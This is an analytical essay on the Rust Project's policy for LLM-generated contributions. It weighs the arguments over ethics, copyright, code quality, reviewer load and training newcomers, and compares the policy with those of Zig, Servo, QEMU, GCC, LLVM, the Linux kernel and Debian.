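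clarfonthey also argues that LLMs can't reason and get results by brute force, trying again until something works. The commenter comex pointed out that people also write code, run it and use the result to decide what to do next. Another participant noted that LLMs had moved on from school arithmetic to unsolved mathematical problems. clarfonthey still didn't think this was reasoning. LLMs have become far better at mathematics since then, and the case for a ban is stronger without this premise, because pollution and low pay are just as bad if the tools work well.

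### From harm to a rule for contributors

Many products have harmful supply chains, including the computers that contributors use, so the RFC has to explain why Rust should refuse this one.

The first argument is about respect. The Code of Conduct requires more of people than the law or the technology industry does, such as being friendly to beginners. clarfonthey argues that companies that take data without permission and ignore website owners' wishes have shown no respect, and that a project founded on respect shouldn't allow unrestricted use of their products.

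The second is money. The Rust Project's copy of the RFC puts the Rust Foundation's 2025 income at $5.1 million and assumes that an employer gives each developer $30,000 a year to spend on LLMs. At that rate, 170 developers would spend as much as the Foundation received. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for running LLMs, has suggested $250,000 for an engineer who earns $500,000. About 20 engineers spending that much would match the Foundation's income.

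The calculation shows how much money is involved, but not how much a ban would save, because most of these developers use LLMs at work and their employers would keep paying for them if Rust rejected the output. clarfonthey would probably reply that Rust sets an example. The RFC argues that the project has more influence than it realises because companies increasingly want memory-safe languages.

The rule also matches the harms poorly. A contributor may have an LLM generate ten solutions, learn from them and submit a new one written by hand, as long as they explain how they did it. This uses as much electricity as submitting one of the ten. But the RFC would reject code from a small model that ran on the contributor's own computer, even if its makers had licensed all the training data. A rule against particular companies or data centres would fit the argument better. clarfonthey considered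 that people might switch from Claude to another model, but doubted that many would.

Diggsey thought ethics should play no part in the decision and asked whether the project would next ban people who eat meat. Diggsey argued that the Code of Conduct exists so that people can work together on Rust, and shouldn't be used to push an agenda. clarfonthey answered that Rust already has an agenda, including memory safety and inclusion. Other commenters replied that the policy didn't judge what people do in their personal lives, and that people can follow a policy without believing in it. So a ban wouldn't have to exclude anyone for their opinions, though the teams would still have to agree to it.

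The RFC raises the question of which benefits of LLMs could justify the harm. In the discussion of clarfonthey's proposal, ahicks92, a blind programmer who once made the compiler automatically reorder the fields of data structures, replied that a friend with no coding knowledge had used Claude to make the game Civilization V playable for blind people. ahicks92 shared the worry about jobs, but wanted people to weigh the good against the harm and thought many of the harms were exaggerated.

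This answers the RFC's question well, but it is a weaker objection to the RFC's rules, which wouldn't stop anyone from adapting a game. The accessibility exception covers tools such as speech-to-text, but it wouldn't let a blind contributor submit compiler code that an LLM wrote, however much time that saved.

### Who would leave?

On 15 May olivia-fl, who had made a few small contributions, wrote in the discussion of clarfonthey's proposal that they didn't plan to make any more because the project seemed to support LLMs. They would consider coming back if the project adopted the ban. Five others wrote much the same. One, who had started learning Rust about seven months earlier, would "assuredly" not contribute under a permissive policy. Another would hesitate to contribute even after a ban, as long as people who favoured LLMs held power in the project.

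Six people in a thread that attracted supporters of the ban can't show how common the feeling is, and jyn514 didn't count the people who would leave because of a ban. jyn514 was worried about losing people already in the project, and rust-lang/rust has few reviewers to spare. The people who wrote to clarfonthey were mostly occasional or future contributors. Losing them would do less damage at first, but the project needs newcomers to become its next reviewers.

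Allowing LLMs had already hurt the project too. In March, a project member's LLM-drafted blog post upset readers. The member retracted it the next day, and the moderators then stopped all discussion of it for 18 days.

In the discussion of jyn514's proposal on 17 May, astrojuanlu complained that people were presenting the choice as Rust with LLMs or no Rust at all, when Rust had been popular for years before LLMs and could survive without them. ChayimFriedman2 agreed that Rust wouldn't die from missing out on any productivity gains, but thought it could die from a split over LLMs or from reviewer burnout. This is a better argument against a ban than jyn514's prediction that members would leave, because it doesn't depend on which side is larger. It is an equally strong argument against forcing reviewers to accept LLM-written code.

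clarfonthey was tired of hearing that one side or the other could never reach consensus, and trusted that "a team of adults" would work something out. But clarfonthey also supported the narrower policy. "I'm certainly the one arguing for the most restrictions", clarfonthey wrote in jyn514's thread on 16 May, and added that any guidance was better than confusion, even if it allowed many LLM contributions. The RFC lets teams adopt their own policies first and leaves it until later to make them consistent. A supporter of a ban could therefore vote for the August policy without giving up.

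### Why were ethics off topic?

jyn514 barred four topics from the policy's own thread: the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs, their environmental impact, the copyright status of their output, and moral judgements about people who use them. Members had already argued about these at length on Zulip without agreeing. jyn514 considered the topics important, but thought the project needed rules for rust-lang/rust whatever the outcome of those debates.

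The first wording was blunt: "No comment on this PR may mention the following topics". Drew DeVault reposted jyn514's list without comment, so readers had to infer the criticism. athena was more direct, quoting the same list in *tell me you're a coward without telling me* on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. The post started a thread that grew to 161 posts by 83 people, in which su_liam asked what the point was of making a policy without discussing its effects on society, the economy or the environment.

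By 19 May jyn514 had softened the wording to "off topic for this PR specifically" and added links to a thread on ethical issues and a longer explanation. The moderators did not lift the restriction. On 17 May apiraino had told the critics "we hear you", but had written that leaving these topics out for the time being was "not negotiable".

It was reasonable to limit one thread to the text that 30 people had to approve, but outsiders had almost nowhere else to debate LLMs more broadly. In the discussion of clarfonthey's proposal, the moderators wrote that a broad debate didn't belong there either. Members were having it in private channels, and the moderators couldn't offer anyone else an alternative. The RFC itself asked commenters not to refute or reinforce its ethical arguments, which is why Diggsey objected that it presented disputed claims as facts.

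The restriction also made it harder to discuss the rules themselves. When Travis Cross opposed a disclosure requirement on 14 May, clarfonthey suspected that people didn't want to disclose LLM use because others might judge them for it. That is an argument about the policy, but in jyn514's thread clarfonthey could only refer to it as "(forbidden topic)".

### Copyright

Two legal questions about LLM-written code are whether anybody owns it and whether it copies something that somebody else owns. The project's directors asked the Rust Foundation's lawyer, who had no significant concerns. According to the summary in the Rust Project's copy of the RFC, the lawyer expected more courts to find that AI-generated code has no copyright. The project can still distribute such code, because nobody has the right to stop it. A person who adds something original owns the addition and can license it to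 the project as usual.

The lawyer noted that an LLM can reproduce code from its training data, but that lawsuits hadn't shown this to be a significant problem so far. The copied pieces are often too small or unoriginal to be copyrighted, but a longer passage could still infringe someone's copyright.

The main American case on ownership is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright for a picture and named a computer program, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that a work needs a human author. The RFC says the Supreme Court upheld this ruling, but the Court only declined to hear the case. The ruling does not settle how much a programmer must contribute to count as the author of code written with an LLM.

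Rust loses little if part of its code has no copyright, because its MIT and Apache licences already let people do almost anything with the code. clarfonthey accepts this but objects to LLMs on ethical grounds. The Rust Foundation's *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on the day clarfonthey opened the RFC, lets employees and contractors use AI to write code. They must check that they are allowed to submit the result, and they need approval to use tools whose makers claim ownership of the output. They must also follow the rules of any community they contribute to, so they would have to obey a ban when contributing to Rust.

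The law in Europe is less clear. The RFC cites a 2023 Czech ruling that a person who wrote a prompt for an image wasn't its author, because the program had made the creative choices. This is one court's decision about an image, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it. jyn514's proposal said that American lawyers had given initial confirmation that LLM output was unlikely to cause problems under US law, but that the project still had to check with lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. jyn514's note still said this on 1 June, and the project doesn't appear to have published any European legal advice since.

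## Should LLM-assisted code be judged on its merits alone?

Other critics think the policy is too strict. They argue that a project should care about the quality of what it merges, and that a competent author who uses an LLM can do work at least as good as handwritten work. They conclude that reviewers should treat an LLM-assisted PR like any other.

The contributor with more than 100 PRs, who resented the move to the mentoring channel, makes this argument in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. They object to a "presumption of inferiority" in the rules and write that LLMs let them produce better contributions than before. Another participant replied that this person had contributed for over a decade without LLMs. That is true, but if LLMs do improve their work, Rust gets worse code from them when they don't use the tools.

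In mid-May, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, Niko Matsakis objected on reviewers' behalf to the draft's list of conditions for LLM-written code. He called the list "overkill and kind of insulting" because, in his view, it implied that team members couldn't trust each other to review code. He understood that it reassured other people, but expected it to age "fairly poorly". He still wanted mandatory disclosure and a separate queue, so he wasn't asking for merit to be the only test.

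The final policy kept the conditions, but it exempts members of the rust-lang organisation from the one he singled out, which keeps LLM-created code out of critical areas. This answers part of his complaint. But a compiler reviewer still can't approve a stranger's LLM-created change to the trait system, however carefully they have read it, even though they may approve a handwritten one.

### How good is the code?

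Project members have had different experiences with LLMs. In the views that nikomatsakis collected in February, Jieyou Xu and Ben Kimock found that writing code themselves was faster than getting it from an LLM. Travis Cross wrote that the best models had become "too good to ignore" in the previous two or three months. Cross added that these models were expensive and took practice to use, so most people's impressions were probably out of date.

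METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect in a randomised trial with 16 developers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on in large open-source projects, where they had five years' experience on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

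Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The trial that people often cite against AI tools measured speed, and its models are long out of date. Its findings on quality slightly favour the merits argument. PRs were of similar quality with and without AI, and developers spent a similar amount of time on them after review. They achieved this by discarding or repairing much of what the AI wrote. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The trial therefore supports the premise about competent authors, but it provides little evidence about output that nobody has cleaned up. It also gives reason to be cautious about the 100-PR contributor's judgement of their own work, because experienced developers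 in the trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, since many keen AI users declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

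The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR also rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. In its original results, that time doubled every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

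According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times in this comparison are closest to those of a new hire or freelancer, because most real work depends on knowledge of a project that the test tasks don't require. The results are therefore a better guide to how models compare with a capable newcomer to the compiler than with somebody who has maintained the trait system for years.

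So the premise about quality is stronger than it was in 2025. If quality were the only concern, the project would have good reason to welcome LLM-created code from newcomers, whose handwritten code is the most likely to be worse than an LLM's. But the policy restricts newcomers most, so the restrictions need another justification.

### Can a reviewer see the merits?

Reviewers can judge code on its merits only if they can find its faults. That can be very difficult in the compiler, so the Rust Project's policy discourages even members from submitting LLM-created code in critical areas.

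Passing tests is a weak sign of quality even in ordinary software. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The agents that wrote the patches date from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to reviewers, so the share may well be lower now.

lcnr, a member of the types team, doubts that careful reading is enough either. While working on a part of the compiler called the search graph, lcnr tried an editor's LLM suggestions and got comments that seemed reasonable but were wrong. lcnr used some of them without noticing. This is one person's experience with an older tool, but lcnr is an expert and was working on familiar code.

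Another contributor, epage, argues that people normally review code to share knowledge and to catch each other's blind spots. LLM-written code, epage says, needs a more tiring line-by-line check, and the person submitting it becomes a second reviewer. epage thinks reviewers who have to work like this will either burn out or start approving changes without reading them properly.

In May, Jack Huey suggested a milder rule that would ask both author and reviewer for extra scrutiny wherever a mistake would be hard to spot, rather than discourage LLM-written changes that could affect soundness. This would have shown more trust in reviewers, but it wouldn't have helped with errors that people miss even when they look closely.

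### Could a proof replace trust in the author?

The best answer to this problem is a machine-checked proof, which is a mathematical argument written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. If an author could give such a proof that a change was sound, the reviewer would have much less reason to care who or what wrote it.

Such proofs used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

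OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the project automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the statements and decide whether they are the right ones.

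For the compiler, the hard part is stating what to prove. The library proofs rule out memory errors in the program that is running. An unsound compiler can run without memory errors and still accept a program that corrupts memory, so the same kind of proof would miss the bugs that worry Rust's reviewers most. Somebody would first have to define exactly which programs the trait system should accept. The standard library's `unsafe` code looks like an easier target, because safety comments already describe many of the conditions it depends on. Tools for this exist, and OpenNET reports that the same project used one of them, Verus, on a generated interpreter written in Rust.

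The policy has no rule about proofs. An author could argue that a proof makes a change non-critical even in a sensitive area, though the Rust Project's stricter guide for reviewers leaves less room for that argument. If authors start attaching useful proofs to their PRs, the "non-critical" condition is the one most likely to age as badly as Matsakis predicted.

### What good code leaves out

Hardly anyone disputes the other premise, that a project should care about the quality of what it merges. But the conclusion follows only if quality is all a project needs from a PR.

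In February, Nicholas Nethercote, a longtime compiler contributor, expected to hear "Judge the code, not the coder" often but considered it a poor argument. Nethercote drew on Peter Naur's essay "Programming as Theory Building", which treats a program as partly the mental models its programmers hold. Programmers need a good model to change the program well, so if everyone who understood a piece of code leaves, it is in a worse state even if the code hasn't changed. An LLM-written PR from a one-time contributor may therefore give Rust a working fix that nobody on the project understands. Another contributor, Nadrieril, made a similar point about the people who come back, learn and share what they know.

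One reply is that Rust also merges handwritten PRs from many people who never return. But those people had to understand their code to write it, at least for a while, and the project had some chance of keeping them. The policy tries to preserve this by asking both the author and the reviewer of LLM-created code to understand it fully. If they do, most of Nethercote's objection no longer applies. Xu is doubtful, having found it very hard to build a lasting mental model of code somebody else wrote.

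The objection is also weak against the contributor with 100 PRs, who probably understands the relevant code better than most people. But a polished PR no longer proves that its author understands the code, so a reviewer who doesn't know the author has to find out in some other way.

Boxy, of the types team, argues that the tool matters even to a reviewer who cares only about the code, because people who don't know that an LLM wrote a text can easily read things into it that nobody meant. For example, a PR description may suggest that its author has misunderstood something when they haven't. A reviewer who knows that an LLM wrote the description can allow for that. This is a good argument for disclosure and is compatible with both premises of the merits argument, but it doesn't justify the stricter conditions.

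### More good code still needs reviewers

Better models could make the shortage of reviewers worse, since every good PR still needs somebody to decide whether Rust wants it.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 PRs merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of the days contributors worked, one person's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. These estimates are rough, and OpenAI can pay people to review code. In rust-lang/rust, a contributor working at that speed would give a volunteer three ordinary working days' worth of code to review for each day the contributor worked.

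LLMs could take over some of the reviewing. One contributor, gmarcosb, found LLM summaries and first-pass reviews quite helpful in another project, Matter, and offered to help set them up for Rust. But the models are weaker at judgement, which is the part of reviewing that takes so much time. In METR's November tests, they did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Designing such tests is quite different from deciding whether Rust should have a new compiler flag, but in both cases there is no automatic way to check whether an answer is good.

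### "No programmer tapes"

Nelson cites Isaac Asimov's 1957 novella "Profession" as a source for the policy's emphasis on understanding, and sums up its lesson as "No programmer tapes."

In the story, people learn a profession in minutes from tapes that put the knowledge straight into their brains. George Platen wants to be a programmer, but officials tell him that his mind is unsuitable for tapes. They send him to an institution where he has to learn slowly from books, and he is ashamed of it. He eventually discovers that society depends on people like him, because somebody has to think of the new things that go on the tapes.

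For Rust, the worry is that contributors who always get their code from an LLM won't become the experts who can judge it. An LLM is arguably worse for training than Asimov's tapes, because the tapes make people competent, while an LLM can supply code without teaching its user anything. But people can also use an LLM to learn, which the policy allows in private.

Members disagree about whether LLMs do more to help or hinder contributors. Ralf Jung thinks LLMs can be great tools for experts but can stop a beginner from becoming one. oli-obk wrote that research repeatedly found that AI slowed people down or hindered their learning, even though those people believed the opposite. Another contributor, fee1-dead, feared that allowing AI would make low effort the most convenient choice. Matsakis hoped that AI would instead bring in people who had been put off by the language barrier or by the work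 of learning a "baroque" codebase.

Under the rules, a newcomer may ask an LLM to explain the compiler, but the Rust Project's guide asks them to fix the easiest issues by hand. Nethercote had complained that an LLM that fixes such an issue "steals a human's learning opportunity". If reviewers judged only the code, they would have no reason to save easy issues for beginners. An LLM could quickly fix them all, and the project would lose one of its main ways of training people.

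This argument doesn't apply to people who are already experts. It also assumes that Rust will keep needing human experts, an assumption that METR's results on judgement support for now. If models become as good at judgement as they are at coding, the project will have to defend its "community of deep experts" as something its members value for its own sake.

### Why not just require responsible use?

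A policy based on merit would probably allow any "responsible and appropriate" use of LLMs. jyn514 considered and rejected this because somebody would have to decide what those words mean. The usual suggestion was that authors review their own work and reviewers hold it to the same standard as any other change.

jyn514's first objection was that this ignores the harm to Rust's reputation and community from work that "feels" LLM-generated. It isn't very persuasive for code, since the same feeling can count against someone who wrote every line by hand. The objection about moderation is better. Authors nearly always believe that they have been responsible, so moderators would have to argue about it afresh each time they closed a PR.

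The final policy still requires such judgements, since "high-quality" is about as vague as "responsible". But an author now has to find a willing reviewer first, and a reviewer who dislikes the code can decline, so moderators don't have to rule on whether it was good enough. This disadvantages authors whose code is good but who can't find anyone to review it.

### Why not trust people with a record?

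Most of the arguments about understanding and training concern newcomers, so the project could have set looser rules for people it already knows. In February, oli-obk suggested this, saying that team members had established trust and could use AI, while new contributions should be "obviously free of AI". Another contributor, marcoieni, wanted reviewers to be able to filter for PRs from members or from people with a certain number of previous contributions.

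jyn514 rejected separate standards partly because they would reinforce existing power structures. There is something to this. Members already decide what gets merged, and under such a rule they could also use tools that they forbade to everyone else. A newcomer with a good LLM-assisted fix would have to work without the LLM for months to earn the right to use it.

The final policy sets separate standards anyway. Newcomers get closer scrutiny, and members are exempt from only one of the five conditions, a much smaller privilege than oli-obk had in mind.

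The exemption also depends on team membership, so someone with 100 good PRs who has never joined a team gets no benefit from that record. A minimum number of merged PRs would fit the merits argument better, but people could reach it with trivial fixes, which LLMs make very easy to produce. The maintainers of each critical area could avoid that problem by naming the outside contributors they trust. This would still favour people the maintainers already know, as the present exemption does.

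## How does the policy compare with those of other open-source projects?

Rust's rules are looser than those of Zig, Servo and QEMU, which ban LLM-written code, and stricter than those of LLVM, the Linux kernel and Debian, which accept it. The compiler project GCC is harder to rank because it accepts some generated code that Rust would reject but rejects a lot that Rust would consider.

### From a total ban to no special rules

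The programming language Zig has the strictest rules of the group. Its *Code of Conduct* bans LLM-generated code and prose, and also forbids using an LLM to fix spelling, translate a message or find a bug. Contributors may not post ideas from brainstorming with a chatbot, even in their own words, or talk about using one. The *Code of Conduct* gives no reason for these rules. *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy* (De Deyne, 2026) relays the explanation that the team reviews PRs mainly to develop contributors it can later trust. Nelson describes mentoring in Rust in much the same way, but wrote a milder rule.

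Zig's ban can keep out working code. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is written in Zig. Its developers changed their own copy of the Zig compiler so that it builds Bun four times faster. According to Willison (2026), the ban is why they don't plan to offer the change to Zig. A Zig core contributor has since explained why the team wouldn't have accepted it anyway, so this is weak evidence that the ban keeps out code Zig would otherwise accept.

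Servo, a web browser engine written in Rust, bans AI-generated content in code, documentation, PRs, issues and comments. The project cites the burden on reviewers, doubts about correctness and security, copyright concerns, and ethical objections to how companies build and run the models. People may still ask an LLM how Servo works, though the project warns that the answers are often wrong.

QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, declines all LLM output solely because of copyright. Its contributors must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's *Code provenance* argues that nobody can clearly make this statement about LLM output while its legal status is unsettled. Contributors may use LLMs for research and debugging.

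GCC, a compiler for C and several other languages, announced its policy on 29 July 2026, a week before Rust. Under its *AI Policy*, the project declines "legally significant" contributions that include LLM-generated content or derive from it. Maintainers may accept smaller ones, as well as generated test cases of any size. Commit messages must mark LLM-generated content with an "Assisted-by:" tag.

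LLVM trusts its contributors more than Rust does, letting them use any tool as long as they read and review everything it generates before asking others to, according to the draft quoted in Kleckner's *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026). DevClass reports that contributors should also label substantial AI-generated content, and that agents may not submit work without a person's approval. The commit that adopted the policy, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, attributes it to a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025.

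The Linux kernel also accepts LLM-assisted code if the code is compatible with the kernel's licence, and a person takes full responsibility for it and signs the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). AI agents can't sign the DCO. These rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

Developers of Debian, an operating system assembled from thousands of programs, voted on LLM policy in August 2026. They ranked eight proposals and "none of the above", and the winner had to beat every other option in a head-to-head count. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that 144 voters preferred a ban to "none of the above" and 257 did not. The ban needed three supporters for every opponent because it would have changed the project's Social Contract, and it fell well short of even a simple majority.

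The winning text holds all contributions to the same standards, whatever tools people used, and encourages disclosure of AI use without requiring it. It won 203 votes to 148 against a proposal that set conditions for AI-assisted work and asked contributors to disclose substantial use. However, 126 voters preferred "none of the above" to the winning text. Under Rust's procedure, a single objector on a ratifying team could have blocked it.

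| Project | Generated code | Disclosure | Comments and reviews | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zig | Rejected | Doesn't arise | No LLM text, translations or LLM-found bugs | Developing contributors |
| Servo | Rejected | Doesn't arise | No LLM text in issues or comments | Review load, quality, copyright and ethics |
| QEMU | Rejected | Requested in bug reports | LLM-assisted bug reports allowed | Copyright |
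| GCC | Small changes and tests only | Required | LLMs may support human review but not replace it | Copyright |
| LLVM | Accepted once the contributor has reviewed it | Expected for substantial use | Contributors must read LLM text before posting it | Review load |
| Linux kernel | Accepted if a person takes responsibility | Tag no longer required | Developers use LLM reviews | Accountability, including for licensing |
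| Debian | Accepted on the usual standards | Encouraged | No special rules | Contributors' own responsibility |
| Rust | Accepted under the experiment's five conditions | Required | No LLM comments, apart from marked quotations and translations; LLM reviews are advisory | Review load and shared understanding |

### What follows from the reason

GCC follows the GNU project's guidelines on when a change is large enough to be copyrighted, which put the threshold at roughly 15 lines of code or text, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). The Rust teams dropped their own copyright threshold in May, after a commenter pointed out that it might class all LLM output as trivial. A line count avoids that problem, but GCC's applies to the whole contribution. Read literally, the rule excludes a 100-line handwritten patch containing five generated lines, although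 a maintainer could accept the same five lines separately.

A copyright rule also does little for tired reviewers, because it regulates what goes into the code rather than what they have to read. QEMU bans LLM-generated patches but allows LLMs in its bug tracker, where it only asks reporters to disclose their use. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes one reporter who filed 120 plausible issues within minutes. Another report took nearly 4,000 words to say that QEMU stops when it is fed corrupted data while moving a virtual machine, and Bennée still couldn't tell whether that mattered. Bennée also suggests that people who automate bug-finding propose a patch too, but QEMU's rules exclude that patch if an LLM writes it.

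The reason for a policy also determines who can make exceptions to it. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that QEMU contributors be allowed to use LLMs for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement. Peter Maydell replied that letting maintainers make exceptions made sense only if the problem was review load, since a maintainer can choose to take on extra reading. He argued that the risk of having to remove copied code later falls on the whole project, so one maintainer shouldn't be able to accept it for everyone. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer could recognise code so specific to QEMU that it was almost certainly not a copy.

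Maydell's argument is the better one, and it fits most of Rust's policy. A Rust reviewer can volunteer to read generated code because the burden falls mainly on that reviewer, but no reviewer can waive the ban on generated documentation, which many other people will read. The argument fits the exemption for critical code less well, because a member of the rust-lang organisation and one willing reviewer can together accept the risk of an unsound compiler, which harms every Rust programmer.

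An ethical rule against LLMs, applied consistently, would depend only on whether somebody used one. Few projects go that far. Servo objects to the energy LLMs consume but doesn't forbid contributors to ask them questions, which also consumes energy. One of Debian's defeated proposals called the climate damage "a deal-breaker" but only encouraged people to avoid LLMs where practical, partly because their use is hard to detect. Zig comes closest to banning all use, though the explanation de Deyne relays is about training contributors, not ethics.

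### One test file and one bug fix

Suppose a contributor has an LLM write a 200-line test file and, separately, a 12-line bug fix for a compiler's type checker. The contributor understands both and discloses that an LLM wrote them.

GCC's maintainers could accept both the test file and the fix. The test file is long enough to be legally significant, but it falls under the exception for tests, which exists because a bad test can be removed later. The fix is too short to be legally significant. If it had needed 40 lines, they would have had to decline it, however good it was. QEMU has no length threshold or exception for tests, so it would decline both. Bonzini's proposal would have allowed both.

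LLVM could also accept both, since the contributor has read them and can answer questions. But DevClass reports that contributors may not use AI on bugs the project has marked as "good first issues", because those exist for people to learn from.

In Rust, the contributor would first have to find a reviewer for each change. The project could accept the test file if a reviewer was willing to read its 200 lines, though the contributor would have to write any long comments by hand. It would probably reject the fix even with an eager reviewer, because type checking is a soundness-sensitive area and the contributor isn't a member of the organisation.

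GCC and Rust could treat the same short fix differently, because GCC's rule depends on how much text the LLM contributed to, while Rust's also depends on what the change could break. GCC did not intend its threshold as a safety check, though, and its maintainers still review the fix like any other patch.

A project with a purely ethical rule would reject both, regardless of how long they were, how well they worked or who had offered to review them. Servo would also reject both, and its three reasons besides ethics would be enough to justify that.

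### What is unusual about Rust's rules

Of these eight projects, only Rust requires a reviewer's agreement before anyone opens an ordinary PR with non-trivial generated code. Bonzini's proposal would have treated larger AI-generated changes as experiments that contributors had to discuss with a maintainer first, and Debian wants people to discuss bulk or automated changes in advance, but Rust's rule applies even to one modest PR. LLVM instead lets contributors open the PR and gives maintainers a standard reply, which asks the contributor to justify why it is "valuable enough to the project for us to review it". That is easier for a newcomer with good code, but somebody has to look at the PR before sending the reply.

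None of the other seven policies has a cap like Rust's on the share of merges. Projects with a ban don't need one. The more permissive projects rely on each contribution being good enough, and don't treat a large number of LLM contributions as a problem in itself. Rust does, because its teams don't want contributors to feel they have to use an LLM.

Rust is also the only one of the eight to be stricter about documentation than about code. Zig and Servo ban both, and GCC applies the same threshold to both. Bonzini put documentation among the first things to allow, since a project can easily delete a paragraph that turns out to be copied. Maydell was least enthusiastic about allowing documentation, because generated code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only human readers can catch a mistake in generated documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended,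 and an LLM that works backwards from the code can only describe what the code does. These are stronger reasons for Rust's ban than the policy's own remark that many people find LLM writing unpleasant. Tsirkin disagreed with Maydell because LLMs help non-native speakers write better English.

The rest of Rust's policy is more conventional. GCC, LLVM, the Linux kernel and Debian hold a person responsible for every contribution. GCC and QEMU allow LLMs for research and debugging, much as Rust allows private use. GCC doesn't let an LLM replace human review or decide what goes into the project. It also exempts code imported from elsewhere, as Rust does with subtrees and dependencies.

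One of the Debian proposals, "Debian is created by humans", cited the Rust and GCC policies as its inspiration. It was stricter than either, since it would have disallowed all AI output in direct contributions, with no experiment and no exception for tests. It beat "none of the above" by 213 votes to 192 but lost to the winning option by 251 to 139.

### Classifications that have gone out of date

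jyn514's April proposal cited other projects' policies as examples. Anyone who still uses that list should add GCC's rule and Debian's vote, which came later.

The kernel has also changed its position on disclosure. Its rules originally asked for a tag naming the AI tool and model version, and Corbet wrote in *docs* that the kernel now required disclosure. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the tag be shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models was "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Another July patch proposed removing the requirement entirely. The kernel dropped the requirement in October, so it is wrong to describe the kernel as requiring tags.

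The bans at Zig, Servo and QEMU have lasted longer. Open Source Says No, an online index of projects that refuse AI-generated work, still listed all three as "Banned" after a recheck on 12 October, though it lists QEMU's ban as covering only code. Zig's rules have become stricter since April, when Willison quoted a version that covered issues, PRs and comments. By July they also covered paraphrasing, brainstorming and finding bugs.

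Other projects are loosening their rules or considering stricter ones. Libreboot, which makes free firmware for starting computers, dropped its total ban in November. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), it now tries to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary. In the mapping project QGIS, *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposes replacing the existing policy with a strict ban. GCC has promised to review its rules by the start of 2027, a deadline that Rust's experiment lacks.
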